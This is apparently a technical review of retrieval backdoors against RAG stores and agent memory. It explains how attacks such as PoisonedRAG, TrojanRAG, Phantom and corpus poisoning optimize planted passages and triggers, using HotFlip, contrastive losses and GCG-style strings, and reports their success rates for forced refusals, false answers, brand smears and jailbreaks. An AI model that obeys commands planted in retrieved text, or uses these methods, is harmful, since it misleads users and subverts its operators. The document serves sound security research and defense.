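# Optimized retrieval triggers that backdoor agent memory and RAG stores

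## Similarity search, agent memory and retrieval backdoors

A retrieval backdoor is an attack on a language-model system that looks up stored text before it answers or acts. The attacker adds a few records to the store and arranges for the system to fetch them only when a query contains a trigger, which may be a word, a phrase or an image. Other queries fetch the usual records, so the system otherwise works as its operator expects. Since 2024, researchers have built such attacks against question-answering systems, medical-record assistants and driving agents. The attacks exploit similarity search, in which a neural network maps each text to a point in a numerical space and the system fetches the stored texts whose points are nearest to the query's.

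### From query to prompt

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies a language model with passages from an outside collection when it answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020) joined a text generator to an index of Wikipedia and distinguished two kinds of memory. The parametric memory is the model's weights, which training adjusts. The non-parametric memory is the index, which an operator can swap for a newer one without retraining. A RAG store is non-parametric memory, and being easy to update also makes it vulnerable, because anyone who can write to it can change the system's output.

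The search depends on an embedding model, or embedder, which turns a text into a list of numbers called its embedding. Training moves the embeddings of a question and a relevant passage closer together and those of irrelevant passages farther away. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) built the Dense Passage Retriever for Wikipedia. It represents each text by 768 numbers. In their example, such a system can match a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* to a passage about the "villain" Sauron, which a keyword search would struggle to do. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and computed all the passage embeddings in advance, so the system has to embed only the question when it arrives.

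It then scores every record against the query. The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Cosine similarity divides that sum by the lengths of the two vectors:

cos(q, r) = (q · r) / (‖q‖ ‖r‖)

Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two embeddings. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If all embeddings have length one, the dot product equals the cosine. Otherwise, the dot product also depends on length, so a record with a very long embedding can outrank records whose embeddings point closer to the query's direction.

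In top-k retrieval, the system keeps the k records with the highest scores. Lewis and colleagues used five or ten passages in training, while Karpukhin and colleagues mention 20 to 100. A program then pastes the text of those records into the prompt, next to the user's query and the operator's instructions, and the language model answers from the combined text. A record that an attacker has planted in the store appears in the prompt in the same form as the genuine ones.

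Agents search in much the same way but store different things. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as databases or web browsers, and many agents keep a memory of past work. *EHRAgent* (2024) describes one that answers questions about hospital records by writing code. It saves code that worked, and for each new question it retrieves the most similar old questions, with their code, as examples. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the general pattern. Each record pairs a past query with the reasoning steps it led to, and the prompt consists of k such pairs followed by the new query. The original *EHRAgent* compares questions by edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one into the other, instead of by embeddings, so a trigger built for an embedder does not work on its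 search.

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) treat agent memory as a table of keys and values, where each key is an old query and its value is the solution. The system embeds and compares only the keys, and retrieves each value with its key. This helps an attacker, because the key can secure retrieval while the value holds the payload, the part meant to change what the model does. A passage planted in a RAG store has to secure retrieval and carry the payload in the same text.

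The two kinds of store also often differ in their embedders. The Dense Passage Retriever uses separate encoders for questions and passages, although *CoT-MoTE* (2023), a paper on passage retrieval, describes sharing one encoder as common practice too. Chen and colleagues note that agents typically use the same encoder for queries and keys. Because that encoder maps both, a planted key made of an ordinary query plus the trigger tends to land near any later query containing the same trigger, but this is not assured with separate encoders.

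### Backdoors in weights and backdoors in stores

The word "backdoor" comes from work on neural networks that an attacker has trained. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a user who pays someone else to train a network and then checks it on test images. A backdoored network passes that check and misbehaves only on inputs with a property the attacker has chosen. They built a street-sign classifier that mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when a small sticker was on it, while accuracy on unmarked images dropped by less than one percentage point. The user's test doesn't reveal the backdoor because the test images contain no stickers.

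Language models can acquire backdoors from their training text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included poisoned documents. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size produced gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise, but 100 were too few. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

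From the outside, a retrieval backdoor looks like one trained into the model. The system behaves normally until the trigger appears, then does what the attacker chose. However, the language model's weights don't change. The payload reaches the model as text in the prompt, and only when the search returns it. *Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024) observes that the structure of RAG lets an attacker get the effect of a backdoor without touching the training process.

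The attacker needs a way to write to the store, which may be as easy as editing a public web page or getting a file onto someone's disk. An operator who finds the planted records can delete them without retraining anything. Replacing the language model with a new version, however, leaves those records in place. In *TrojanRAG*, Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2024) give this as a reason to attack retrieval rather than the model's weights, where further fine-tuning can wipe out a backdoor. Souly and colleagues saw a milder effect, in which a backdoor that switched the output from English to German slowly weakened as they kept training the poisoned models on clean text.

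### An example in two dimensions

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to show how a trigger works. Suppose that every embedding has length one, so that an angle describes it completely. Three clean records lie at 0, 20 and −15 degrees, and the attacker has planted one at 90 degrees. A normal query falls at 10 degrees. Adding the trigger to the same query moves it to 75 degrees. The cosines are then:

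| Record | Normal query (10°) | Triggered query (75°) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, 0° | 0.98 | 0.26 |
| Clean, 20° | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| Clean, −15° | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Planted, 90° | 0.17 | 0.97 |

If the system fetches a single record, the normal query gets a clean one and the triggered query gets the planted one. With k = 3, the normal query still gets only clean records. The triggered query gets the planted record first, then the clean records at 20 and 0 degrees, which score poorly but are included because top-k retrieval always returns k records. The prompt then contains the payload and two clean records, and the language model may follow either. An attacker who wants every retrieved record to be a planted one has to plant at least k records. Three of them at 85, 90 and 95 degrees would take all three places for the triggered query, and the normal query would still fetch none of them.

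A single planted record enters the top k when it is more similar to the query than the k-th most similar clean record is. The attacker wants this to happen for triggered queries but not for normal ones. In the example, with k = 3, the third most similar clean record has a similarity of 0.91 for the normal query and 0.00 for the triggered one. The similarity drops so far because the trigger moves the query away from all the clean records, which helps the attacker as much as moving it closer to the planted record.

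An attacker can get this separation by optimizing the embedder, the planted passage or the trigger. Cheng and colleagues train the embedder on triggered queries paired with planted texts, while keeping the language model frozen. This changes where all the points lie in the embedding space. The victim must then install the attacker's embedder, in the paper's scenario by downloading it from a public platform.

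Chaudhari and colleagues craft the passage without changing the embedder. The trigger is an ordinary word, such as a brand name, that users will type on their own. The attacker cannot control where that word moves a query and can only position the passage to suit. Suppose the word shifts the query from 10 degrees to just 35. A passage at 40 degrees is then easily retrieved when the word is present, with a cosine above 0.99. For the normal query it scores 0.87, below the 0.91 needed to reach the top three. But the margin is thin, and a different normal query at 15 degrees would retrieve the passage, which would score 0.91 when only 0.87 is needed.

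The remaining choice is to optimize the trigger itself. In AgentPoison, Chen and colleagues search for a short string of words that moves almost any query into an empty region of the embedding space, where the planted keys also lie. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, extend the idea to selective memory, in which a language model extracts and rewrites facts before storing them. The trigger may also be a visual mark on a screenshot, as in *MemVenom* (2026). Being free to choose the trigger lets the attacker move triggered queries far from ordinary ones, but few users would type such a string by chance. The attacker has to type it or get it into the query by some other route, such as a web page that the agent reads.

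Searching for a passage or a trigger usually requires white-box access to an embedder, because the attacker uses its gradients to estimate how replacing one token with another would change the similarities. If the victim's embedder is unknown, the attacker uses an open one as a surrogate and hopes that the result also works on the victim's.

### Measures of success and stealth

Papers on these attacks report similar quantities under similar names but define them differently enough to mislead readers. In their survey *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found no standard datasets or common evaluation protocol for attacks on RAG.

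The retrieval success rate is the share of triggered queries that fetch planted records. Wang and colleagues count a query as a success if the planted record appears anywhere in the top k. Chaudhari and colleagues report the complement, a failure rate, with k = 5. Chen and colleagues count a query as a success only if *all* the records it fetches are planted, even though their optimization goal requires just one. The triggered query in the example, with k = 3 and a single planted record, is a success by the first two definitions and a failure by the third. The definitions are equivalent at k = 1, which Wang and colleagues use for their main results.

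For the attack to succeed, the system must retrieve the planted text and then act on it. The end-to-end success rate is the share of triggered queries that lead to the answer or action the attacker wanted. Chen and colleagues report how often the agent chooses the target action once retrieval has succeeded, and separately how often the final harm occurs, such as a collision in a driving task. The first figure leaves out failed retrievals, so it isn't comparable with an end-to-end rate from another paper. The rate without an attack also matters. When Chaudhari and colleagues tested an attack that makes a model refuse to answer, the small model Gemma-2B already refused about half of the test queries before they had planted anything.

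Benign accuracy is how often the poisoned system is right on queries without the trigger, and it is meaningful only when compared with the clean system's accuracy. Wang and colleagues ran the attack of Dong and colleagues, whose planted records resemble ordinary queries, on a personal assistant with a plain RAG store, and benign accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.46. They attribute the fall to planted and clean records lying in the same region of the embedding space, so that normal queries fetched both. Benign accuracy can also fail to reveal that planted records are reaching the prompt, because the model may still answer correctly. Ni and colleagues describe a more direct check, used to evaluate the BadRAG attack, that counts how many clean queries fetch at least one planted passage.

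The poisoning rate is the share of records in the store that are planted. Wang and colleagues planted one record in a memory of 2,000, a rate of 0.05%. A low rate is less impressive than it sounds, because top-k retrieval ranks records by their closeness to the query, regardless of what share of the store is planted. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the memory from 1,000 clean records to 7,000, their one planted record's share of the store fell to about a seventh of what it had been, but the record still came first for more than 95% of triggered queries.

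"Stealth" has at least three meanings in this literature. Wang and colleagues use it to mean that normal queries do not fetch the planted record. Chen and colleagues also want a triggered query to read like a normal one. They estimate this by using a small language model to compute the query's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is, which is high for garbled strings. The third meaning is that the planted record looks natural to a person or filter inspecting the store.

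An attack can have one of these properties and lack another. Dong and colleagues' records read like ordinary entries, but they badly disrupted normal queries in Wang and colleagues' test. *Phantom* uses a common word as its trigger, so a filter on incoming queries has nothing unusual to detect. A filter on the store may still catch its passage, because the retrieval part is optimized only for similarity and not for readability.

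## Always-retrieved passages and backdoored retrievers, 2023 to May 2024

Most attacks on similarity search need a text whose embedding falls in a chosen place, and text is hard to optimize. A program can improve an image by adjusting each pixel slightly, but it can change a text only by replacing tokens, which are words or parts of words, with others from a fixed vocabulary. Nearly all later attacks that optimize text for retrieval use some version of a method that Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues introduced in *HotFlip* (2017).

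### How HotFlip chooses a token

With a passage of 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, there are about 1.5 million possible single-token swaps. Testing them all would take 1.5 million model runs to make one change. HotFlip estimates the effect of every swap from one forward pass, which computes the score, and one backward pass, which computes its gradient. The gradient is the rate at which the score changes as each input number changes.

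A language model or embedder first turns each token into a vector. Let e_a be the vector of the current token a, e_b that of a possible replacement b, and g the gradient of the similarity score with respect to the vector at that position. The swap changes the input by e_b − e_a, so the estimated change in the score is:

Δ ≈ (e_b − e_a) · g

Suppose that these vectors have only two entries, and that g = (0.4, −0.2). The estimates for three candidates are then:

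| Token | Vector | Vector · g | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | (1.0, 0.5) | 0.30 | – |
| A | (1.5, 1.0) | 0.40 | +0.10 |
| B | (1.0, −1.0) | 0.60 | +0.30 |
| C | (−0.5, 0.5) | −0.30 | −0.60 |

The program would choose B. The current token's 0.30 is the same in every comparison, so the program can rank candidates by e_b · g alone, which a single matrix multiplication computes for the whole vocabulary.

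The estimate assumes that the score changes at a constant rate between the two tokens' vectors. Over such a large step it often doesn't, so the true gain from B could be much smaller than 0.30 or even negative. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore compute a new gradient after each swap. They also use beam search, which keeps several partly changed texts at each step instead of only the best one.

They designed the method to fool text classifiers, and their main experiments used single characters as tokens. Changing one letter of the word "mood" made a classifier relabel an article about Soweto from world news to science and technology. Using beam search and changing at most 10% of the characters, they fooled the classifier on more than 90% of articles, counting only errors made with a confidence of at least 0.9.

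Whole words were harder to swap because the changed sentence still had to mean the same thing. With one or two swaps, HotFlip produced only 41 successful examples, 2% of the test sentences that the classifier had labeled correctly. An attacker planting a new passage in a store has no original meaning to preserve and can accept any token that raises the retrieval score. This makes HotFlip well suited to attacks on retrieval and explains why the resulting passages tend to be garbled.

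### Passages for every query, passages for one question

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, used the method to build passages that a system would retrieve for almost any query. Their attack, known as corpus poisoning, looks for the passage a with the highest average similarity to a set Q of sample queries:

maximize over a: (1/|Q|) Σ E_q(q) · E_p(a)

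Here E_q and E_p are the encoders for queries and passages. Because the query embeddings are fixed, this average equals the dot product of the passage's embedding with the average query embedding. The program starts from a random genuine passage of 50 tokens. At each of 5,000 steps, it picks a token at random and swaps it using HotFlip. To make several passages, Zhong and colleagues group similar queries into clusters and build one passage for each cluster.

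They counted a success when at least one planted passage reached the top 20 for a query not used in the optimization. Against Contriever, an embedder trained without labelled pairs of questions and passages, a single passage succeeded on 84.2% of test queries from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. Ten passages raised this to 98.1%. Embedders trained on labelled pairs were much more resistant. Against the Dense Passage Retriever, one passage never succeeded and 50 passages succeeded on 18.8% of queries. But with 500 passages, the success rate exceeded 50% for every embedder they tested on that dataset.

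The passages also worked on subjects outside the data used to build them. Fifty passages built for Contriever from Natural Questions succeeded on 94.1% of queries to a collection of financial texts. They almost always failed against other embedders, with success rates below 0.5% even between two versions of Contriever. The attacker also needs a good sample of queries. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) describes the original attack as assuming access to a complete set of training queries.

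Since the attack has no trigger condition, its success rate also measures the damage to normal use. An operator who checks a few ordinary searches will repeatedly find the same strange passage. Retrieval alone also does little to control the answer. When Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) ran the attack against a question-answering system in *PoisonedRAG*, almost every retrieved text was planted, but the language model gave the answer they wanted for only 1% of questions from Natural Questions. Zhong and colleagues could start each passage with a fixed sentence of misinformation, but with ten passages this lowered the attack's success rate from 98.1% to 59.6%.

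PoisonedRAG instead targets one chosen question. The attacker might pick "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and the false answer "Tim Cook". Zou and colleagues build each planted text from two parts, one to get the text retrieved and one to lead the language model to the false answer. For the second part, they prompt GPT-4 to write about 30 words that support the false answer, check that a model given those words gives that answer, and try again if it doesn't. This took fewer than three attempts on average.

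An attacker without access to the embedder uses the question itself as the retrieval part, since no other text is more similar to it. An attacker with white-box access can optimize that part further with HotFlip, but this gained little in tests by Zou and colleagues. They planted five texts for each of 100 questions in a store of 2.7 million, and both versions produced the false answer for 97% of the questions from Natural Questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from more than one passage, the simple version reached 99% and the optimized one 94%.

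Both parts of the planted text contribute to the attack. On Natural Questions, texts containing only a copy of the question were always retrieved but produced the false answer in 3% of cases. Texts containing only the persuasive part produced it in only 69%, because the search often missed them. The system retrieved five texts per question, as many as the attacker had planted, so the model often saw no genuine passage. The attack succeeded less often when the system retrieved more texts.

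PoisonedRAG rarely affects questions it does not target. In a test by Zou and colleagues, the copied-question version affected retrieval for 0.3% of 1,000 such questions. Rewording the targeted questions lowered the attack's success rate on Natural Questions only from 97% to 87%. But the attacker has to know in advance what people will ask, and needs new texts for each question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) later described CorruptRAG, which needs one text per question instead of five but still cannot target questions the attacker did not foresee.

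A trigger is meant to leave ordinary queries unaffected, unlike corpus poisoning, and to let the attacker influence unanticipated questions that contain it. This requires the embedder to give the trigger more weight than the subject of the question. One way to achieve this is to train the embedder to do so.

### Grammar mistakes as a trigger

In February 2024, the same month as PoisonedRAG, Long, Deng and colleagues trained an embedder to retrieve planted passages when a query contained grammatical errors (*Whispers in Grammars*). In their scenario, the attacker needs only to tamper with the data someone else will use to train the embedder and later plant passages in the store, without access to the model itself.

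The attack put errors into 20% of the training pairs, in both the question and the passage that answers it. The errors came from a corpus of essays by learners of English, in which annotators had marked 27 types of mistake, such as wrong articles, prepositions and verb forms. A program made each substitution as often as it occurred in the essays. Every question kept its correct passage, so a person checking the pairs for wrong answers would find none.

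The backdoor comes from how embedders learn to tell the right passage for a question from wrong ones, called negatives. If the question and the right passage both contain errors and the negatives don't, the embedder can use the errors to identify the match. It learns to place texts with errors near one another, whatever their subject. An attacker can then add errors to passages on any subject and plant them, and queries that contain errors will tend to retrieve them.

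Long and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the negatives. Some training schemes use "hard" negatives, passages that share many words with the question but don't contain the answer. These came mostly from clean text. Other schemes reuse passages that belong to other questions in the same training batch. Some of those contained errors, which taught the embedder to push flawed texts apart. On WebQuestions, another question-answering dataset, a planted passage reached the top five for 3.5% of flawed queries with batch negatives alone and for 59.9% with hard negatives alone. With a mixture of both, removing the poisoned passages from the batch negatives raised the rate from 10.3% to 50.1%.

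Hard negatives usually improve a retriever, so a victim who uses them to improve the product may also strengthen the backdoor. But hard negatives used alone also made the backdoor less selective, and planted passages appeared in the top five results for 14.5% of error-free queries.

For their main tests, Long and colleagues trained the Dense Passage Retriever with a mixture of negatives that hid the backdoor better. They planted 10,000 flawed passages among 21 million from Wikipedia, a poisoning rate of 0.048%. The share of flawed queries with a planted passage in the top five ranged from 8.8% on CuratedTREC to 52.2% on SQuAD, and was 18.9% on Natural Questions. For error-free queries, the share stayed below 1.5% on all five datasets. The backdoored retriever still placed the correct passage in the top five for 67.4% of error-free questions from Natural Questions, compared with 68.5% for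 a clean retriever.

The planted texts also looked more natural than those of Zhong and colleagues. GPT-2, a small language model, assigned them probabilities similar to those of ordinary Wikipedia passages, while the probabilities of the passages made with HotFlip were clearly different.

These experiments measured retrieval, not what a language model does with the retrieved text. The planted passages were randomly chosen Wikipedia texts, unrelated to the questions. In one example, a question about the height of the actor who plays Hagrid retrieves an advertisement for a skirt. That may be enough for a spammer whose text appears directly in search results, but a language model that receives the same advertisement along with some relevant passages could easily ignore it.

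The trigger is also hard to control. Long and colleagues cite an estimate of 13.5 mistakes per 100 words in emails, a rate at which a ten-word question would contain more than one on average. The attacker therefore reaches many people but cannot choose which ones, and an operator who tests on real queries instead of benchmark questions has a good chance of noticing something wrong. Rewriting queries also removes the trigger. In a smaller test, paraphrasing the flawed queries with ChatGPT cut the top-five rate from 6.6% to 0.1%, about the same as for clean ones. Long and colleagues object that an operator would have to foresee the attack, but a system that rewrites queries for some other reason would get much of the same protection. All the tests were in English.

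### TrojanRAG

Three months later, Cheng and colleagues described TrojanRAG, in which the attacker controls both the trigger and the answer. The attacker both trains the embedder and fills the store, then publishes the two together as a ready-made component. This requires no information about the victim's language model.

Cheng and colleagues use two types of trigger. The first is a short, meaningless token that hardly ever occurs in normal text, which they insert three times into a query. It suits an attacker who types the query to produce false output, for instance to spread as a rumour. The second is an everyday phrase that people use to begin requests. Ordinary users type it without knowing what it does, and become the victims.

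The attacker selects some training questions, adds a trigger to them and chooses a false answer. A second language model, GPT-4 by default, writes several short contexts that support this answer for each question. For Natural Questions, Cheng and colleagues prepared 1,200 questions this way, about 2% of the training queries, with five contexts each. They added the resulting 6,000 records to a store of 5.2 million.

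Training then pulls each triggered question towards its planted contexts. For a triggered question q*, with M planted contexts t and K irrelevant texts k drawn from the store, the loss is:

L = −(1/M) Σᵢ log [ exp(s(q*, tᵢ)/α) / Σⱼ exp(s(q*, kⱼ)/α) ]

The function s is the similarity of two embeddings, and α is a constant called the temperature. The loss falls when the similarity to the planted contexts rises or the similarity to the irrelevant texts drops, and a smaller α makes the loss more sensitive to differences between these similarities. The retriever is trained the same way on clean questions and their correct passages, which is meant to preserve normal retrieval. This is ordinary contrastive training with some false pairs added, so the attacker needs no special optimization method.

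A component can carry several backdoors at once. Cheng and colleagues divide questions by their question word, so that every triggered "who" question leads to one name, every "where" question to one country and every "when" question to one year. Mapping many questions to a single answer gives the embedder a simpler pattern to learn than a separate answer for each would. The overall objective adds up the loss on clean queries and the loss for each backdoor:

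R(θ) = R_c(θ) + Σ_τ R_τ(θ)

where θ stands for the embedder's weights and τ runs over the triggers.

They describe the backdoors as orthogonal, meaning that training one should not disturb the others or the clean task. Their proof assumes that each task's loss is convex, so that training can't get stuck in a local minimum, but a neural network's loss generally isn't convex. The proof also assumes that each update is orthogonal to the gradients of all the other tasks, but their published algorithm only minimizes the sum of the tasks' losses. Better evidence comes from their projection of the embeddings onto a few dimensions, where queries with different triggers formed separate clusters, away from the clean queries.

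The last component is a knowledge graph, which stores facts as a subject, a relation and an object. The second language model reduces each question, its answer and its contexts to one such triple, and the attacker adds this to the texts that the question should match. A triple states the false claim in a few words, without the surrounding detail that varies between contexts. In the paper's tests, adding triples improved retrieval for both triggered and clean queries.

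Cheng and colleagues mainly tested TrojanRAG with the Dense Passage Retriever, five retrieved texts and language models of about 7 billion parameters. The table gives the results for one of these models, Vicuna. An answer counts as a match if it contains the exact target, which is the attacker's answer in the attack columns and the correct answer in the accuracy columns. The last two datasets are for classification tasks, with SST-2 used to label film reviews as positive or negative and AGNews used to identify the topics of news items.

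| Dataset | Attacker's answer, clean system | Attacker's answer, rare token | Attacker's answer, everyday phrase | Benign accuracy, clean system | Benign accuracy, rare-token backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 5.0% | 90.0% | 89.0% | 42.0% | 39.3% |
| WebQuestions | 6.7% | 74.8% | 90.0% | 38.3% | 37.6% |
| HotpotQA | 4.3% | 75.0% | 60.9% | 20.5% | 19.8% |
| MS MARCO | 5.7% | 80.3% | 74.3% | 9.9% | 11.1% |
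| SST-2 | 5.3% | 98.7% | 97.0% | 92.1% | 92.2% |
| AGNews | 1.0% | 86.3% | 70.7% | 89.8% | 89.7% |

The backdoor lowered benign accuracy by less than three points on Natural Questions and changed it even less on the other datasets. The two classification tasks provide the clearest evidence of stealth, because the clean system is right about 90% of the time and its accuracy has plenty of room to fall. On MS MARCO, the clean system gives the exact correct answer for only a tenth of questions, so accuracy there is a poor measure of damage. Benign accuracy also doesn't account for the many ordinary users who will include an everyday trigger phrase and get false answers, which increases the chance that someone complains.

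HotpotQA was among the harder targets, with 60.9% for the everyday phrase. Cheng and colleagues observe that the attack worked less well on questions requiring several steps than on simple ones, and less well on AGNews, which has four topics, than on SST-2, which has two labels. The lowest figure for any of the four models on these datasets was 56.0%, for ChatGLM on AGNews with the everyday phrase.

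ChatGLM produced the attacker's answer to 57.0% of the Natural Questions queries without an attack, so its rise to 83.5% with TrojanRAG is a much smaller effect than Vicuna's. For comparison, Cheng and colleagues tried to plant a backdoor through examples in the prompt instead of through retrieval. With Vicuna on Natural Questions, this produced the attacker's answer in only 14.5% of cases.

Asking the language model to reason step by step before answering did not protect against the attack. On Natural Questions with Vicuna and the rare token, it raised the attack's success rate from 90.0% to 96.5%. Step-by-step reasoning from false premises can lead a model to the false conclusion more reliably. Retrieving more texts first increased the attack's success, then reduced it.

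Cheng and colleagues also used the backdoor to jailbreak models, making them comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse. The results depended heavily on the model and the measure. With the rare-token version, five models reproduced the retrieved harmful text exactly in 15% to 61% of cases. GPT-4, acting as a judge, rated 29% to 92% of the responses as harmful. LLaMA-2 and ChatGLM resisted more than Vicuna and Gemma.

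The jailbreaking test was built much less stealthily than the others. Half of the queries in its dataset were poisoned, and the store contained 2.5 million planted records and 1 million clean ones. These numbers are possible only because the attacker supplies the whole store. Someone who can only slip a few records into another person's store could not reach them.

It is also unclear how well the trigger works on questions for which the attacker has written nothing. PoisonedRAG fails on such questions by design. TrojanRAG's shared answers should help, since a triggered "who" question can still fetch a context that contains the chosen name. But that context was written to answer a different question, and the language model may not accept it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in that their method assumes all contexts are already in the database and does not cover open sources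 such as search engines.

### The price of controlling the embedder

TrojanRAG requires little computing power. Cheng and colleagues trained their embedders on four consumer Nvidia 3090 graphics cards, and GPT-4 usually needed two or three rounds to write a suitable context. They also backdoored two newer embedders, BGE-Large and UAE-Large, and found that the attack was stronger when normal retrieval was better.

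Getting a victim to use the attacker's embedder is harder. Zou and colleagues say they attack only the store partly because many RAG systems use an embedder released by a large company such as Meta or Google, which would be hard to compromise. Long and colleagues' attacker doesn't have to distribute a model but must corrupt a fifth of someone's training data. For Natural Questions, which has about 59,000 training questions, that would be nearly 12,000 pairs.

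An operator who controls the embedder also has more opportunities to find or remove the backdoor. Cheng and colleagues suggest inspecting a store for unusual clusters of records before attaching it to a model. The operator can also switch to an embedder from a trusted source and re-embed all the records. The planted texts would still be there, and some might still be retrieved for the questions GPT-4 wrote them to address, but the new embedder would not have learned to link the trigger to them. Phantom and BadRAG, which appeared within weeks of TrojanRAG, don't depend on a backdoored embedder because they optimize only the planted passages.

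## Phantom and BadRAG: passages retrieved on an ordinary word

Phantom appeared in May 2024 and BadRAG in June. In both attacks, the trigger is a word that people already type, such as the name of a company, an athlete or a politician, so the attacker doesn't have to change anyone's query.

TrojanRAG could also use everyday phrases as triggers, but these were ways of opening a request and were unrelated to its subject. A name used as a trigger selects queries by subject, so an attacker can use it to smear a brand or cut off information about a competitor. However, a store that people consult about Netflix probably holds good passages about Netflix, and the planted passage has to outrank them.

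### Phantom's retrieval objective

In the main scenario of Chaudhari and colleagues, an assistant on someone's computer searches the local files, and the attacker gets one file onto the disk, for instance through a spam email. The attacker doesn't need to know what else is in the store, but the basic version of the attack assumes white-box access to both the embedder and the language model.

The planted passage consists of a retrieval string, a generator string and a command, in that order. The retrieval string makes the search return the passage. The command states in plain English what the model should do. The generator string makes the model more likely to follow the command, though some models don't require it. All the parts have to fit into one passage because RAG systems cut documents into pieces of fixed size and could otherwise return the retrieval string without the command.

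To build the retrieval string, Chaudhari and colleagues take n queries on unrelated subjects that don't contain the trigger, and make a copy of each with the trigger appended. The loss is:

L = (1/n) Σⱼ [ sim(p, qⱼ) − sim(p, qⱼ + trigger) ]

Here p is the planted passage and sim is the similarity of two embeddings. Minimizing the loss lowers the passage's average similarity to the plain queries and raises it for the triggered ones. The two queries in a pair differ only in the trigger, so any similarity due to the question's subject counts about equally in both terms and largely cancels.

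If similarity is measured by the dot product, the loss simplifies to −p · d, where p is now the passage's embedding and d is the average shift that the trigger word causes in a query's embedding. The attacker therefore looks for a text whose embedding points in the direction of that shift.

The search uses HotFlip. It starts from a row of mask tokens, which are placeholders in the embedder's vocabulary, and replaces each in turn with the best candidate. The command is already in place during this search, but the generator string is added afterward, so the final passage's embedding differs slightly from the one the search optimized.

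Longer retrieval strings work much better. For the trigger "Xbox", a 32-token string failed to bring the passage into the top five for 82.3% of queries. The failure rate fell to 56% with 64 tokens, 4% with 128 and zero with 256. Increasing the number of passes over the string from four to eight reduced the failure rate from 5.3% to 1.3%, but 16 and 32 passes brought no further improvement.

Chaudhari and colleagues tested whether an attacker could skip the optimization and repeat the trigger many times instead. They tried this with "Xbox", "LeBron James" and "Netflix", and the passage never reached the top five. They explain that a well-trained embedder responds to the meaning of a whole text, and a repeated word has little meaning. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) later used keyword stuffing as one of several baselines for attacks on all queries about a concept. Its optimized passages outperformed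 these baselines whether the attacker planted one, five or ten.

### Which words make workable triggers

The attacker can't change how the embedder treats a word, so some words won't work. Chaudhari and colleagues state the condition precisely. Let f(q) be the embedding of a query and s(q) its similarity to the last record that makes the top k. A trigger is viable if there is some point v in the embedding space such that:

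v · f(q) > s(q) for every query with the trigger

v · f(q) < s(q) for every query without it

If s(q) is roughly the same for all queries, a flat boundary must separate the triggered queries from the others. The attacker can check for this with a sample of queries before writing any passage.

They tested the idea on 198 words from the queries in MS MARCO, a collection of real web searches. For each word they took 50 queries that contained it and 50 that didn't. A linear classifier separated the two groups almost perfectly for nearly every word, so it couldn't distinguish good triggers from bad ones. This is unsurprising because in a space with hundreds of dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any two groups of 50 points. The distance between the two groups' average embeddings predicted reasonably well which words would work, especially when that distance was very large or very small.

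A good trigger is therefore a word that greatly changes a query's embedding, whatever else the query contains. The brand and celebrity names in the main experiments evidently do this, although Chaudhari and colleagues chose them because they are common in real queries and because the companies and people have reputations that could be damaged.

In the same test, Chaudhari and colleagues called a word viable if the attack succeeded more than once. They chose this low threshold because it split the 198 words roughly in half, so for about half of the words the attack worked at most once. The main results are therefore selective, and the success rates for "Netflix" or "Spotify" are a poor guide to what an attacker could do with a word picked at random.

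### Phantom's effect on the answers

The attack also requires the language model to follow the command in the retrieved passage. The command alone was enough to make all four models in the main test refuse to answer. It was also enough to make Gemma-2B and Llama3-8B express a hostile opinion about the trigger, but Vicuna-7B and Gemma-7B did so in fewer than half of the cases on average.

For those two models, Chaudhari and colleagues added a generator string of 16 tokens. They optimized it so that the model, given the complete prompt with the user's question and the retrieved passages, would be likely to begin its answer with a chosen opening. For m triggered queries, the loss is:

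L = −Σⱼ log Pr(opening | promptⱼ)

An existing method called GCG searches for such strings by changing one token at a time. Phantom's variant changes several tokens at once, and fewer as the search goes on, so it needs fewer rounds. With 16 rounds, the string raised the success rate by about 38 percentage points for both models. Putting the string after the command instead of before it reduced success with Vicuna-7B from between 81% and 89% to between 40% and 48%.

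The main experiment used Contriever as the embedder and retrieved five passages per query from MS MARCO, with one planted passage added to the collection. It tested each trigger word on 25 real queries that already contained it and repeated everything with three random seeds. The table shows how often the search missed the planted passage and, for each model, how often the answer met the attacker's goal without and with the attack.

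| Goal | Trigger | Retrieval failed | Vicuna-7B | Llama3-8B | Gemma-2B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | iPhone | 9.3% | 13.3 → 88.0% | 6.7 → 74.6% | 52.0 → 93.3% | 49.3 → 80.0% |
| Refusal | Netflix | 2.7% | 33.3 → 97.3% | 12.0 → 93.3% | 50.7 → 86.7% | 57.3 → 85.3% |
| Refusal | Spotify | 0.0% | 16.0 → 100.0% | 18.6 → 81.3% | 50.7 → 92.0% | 57.3 → 66.7% |
| Hostile opinion | Amazon | 9.3% | 0 → 89.3% | 0 → 88.0% | 0 → 80.0% | 0 → 82.7% |
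| Hostile opinion | LeBron James | 4.0% | 0 → 81.3% | 0 → 96.0% | 0 → 90.7% | 0 → 82.7% |
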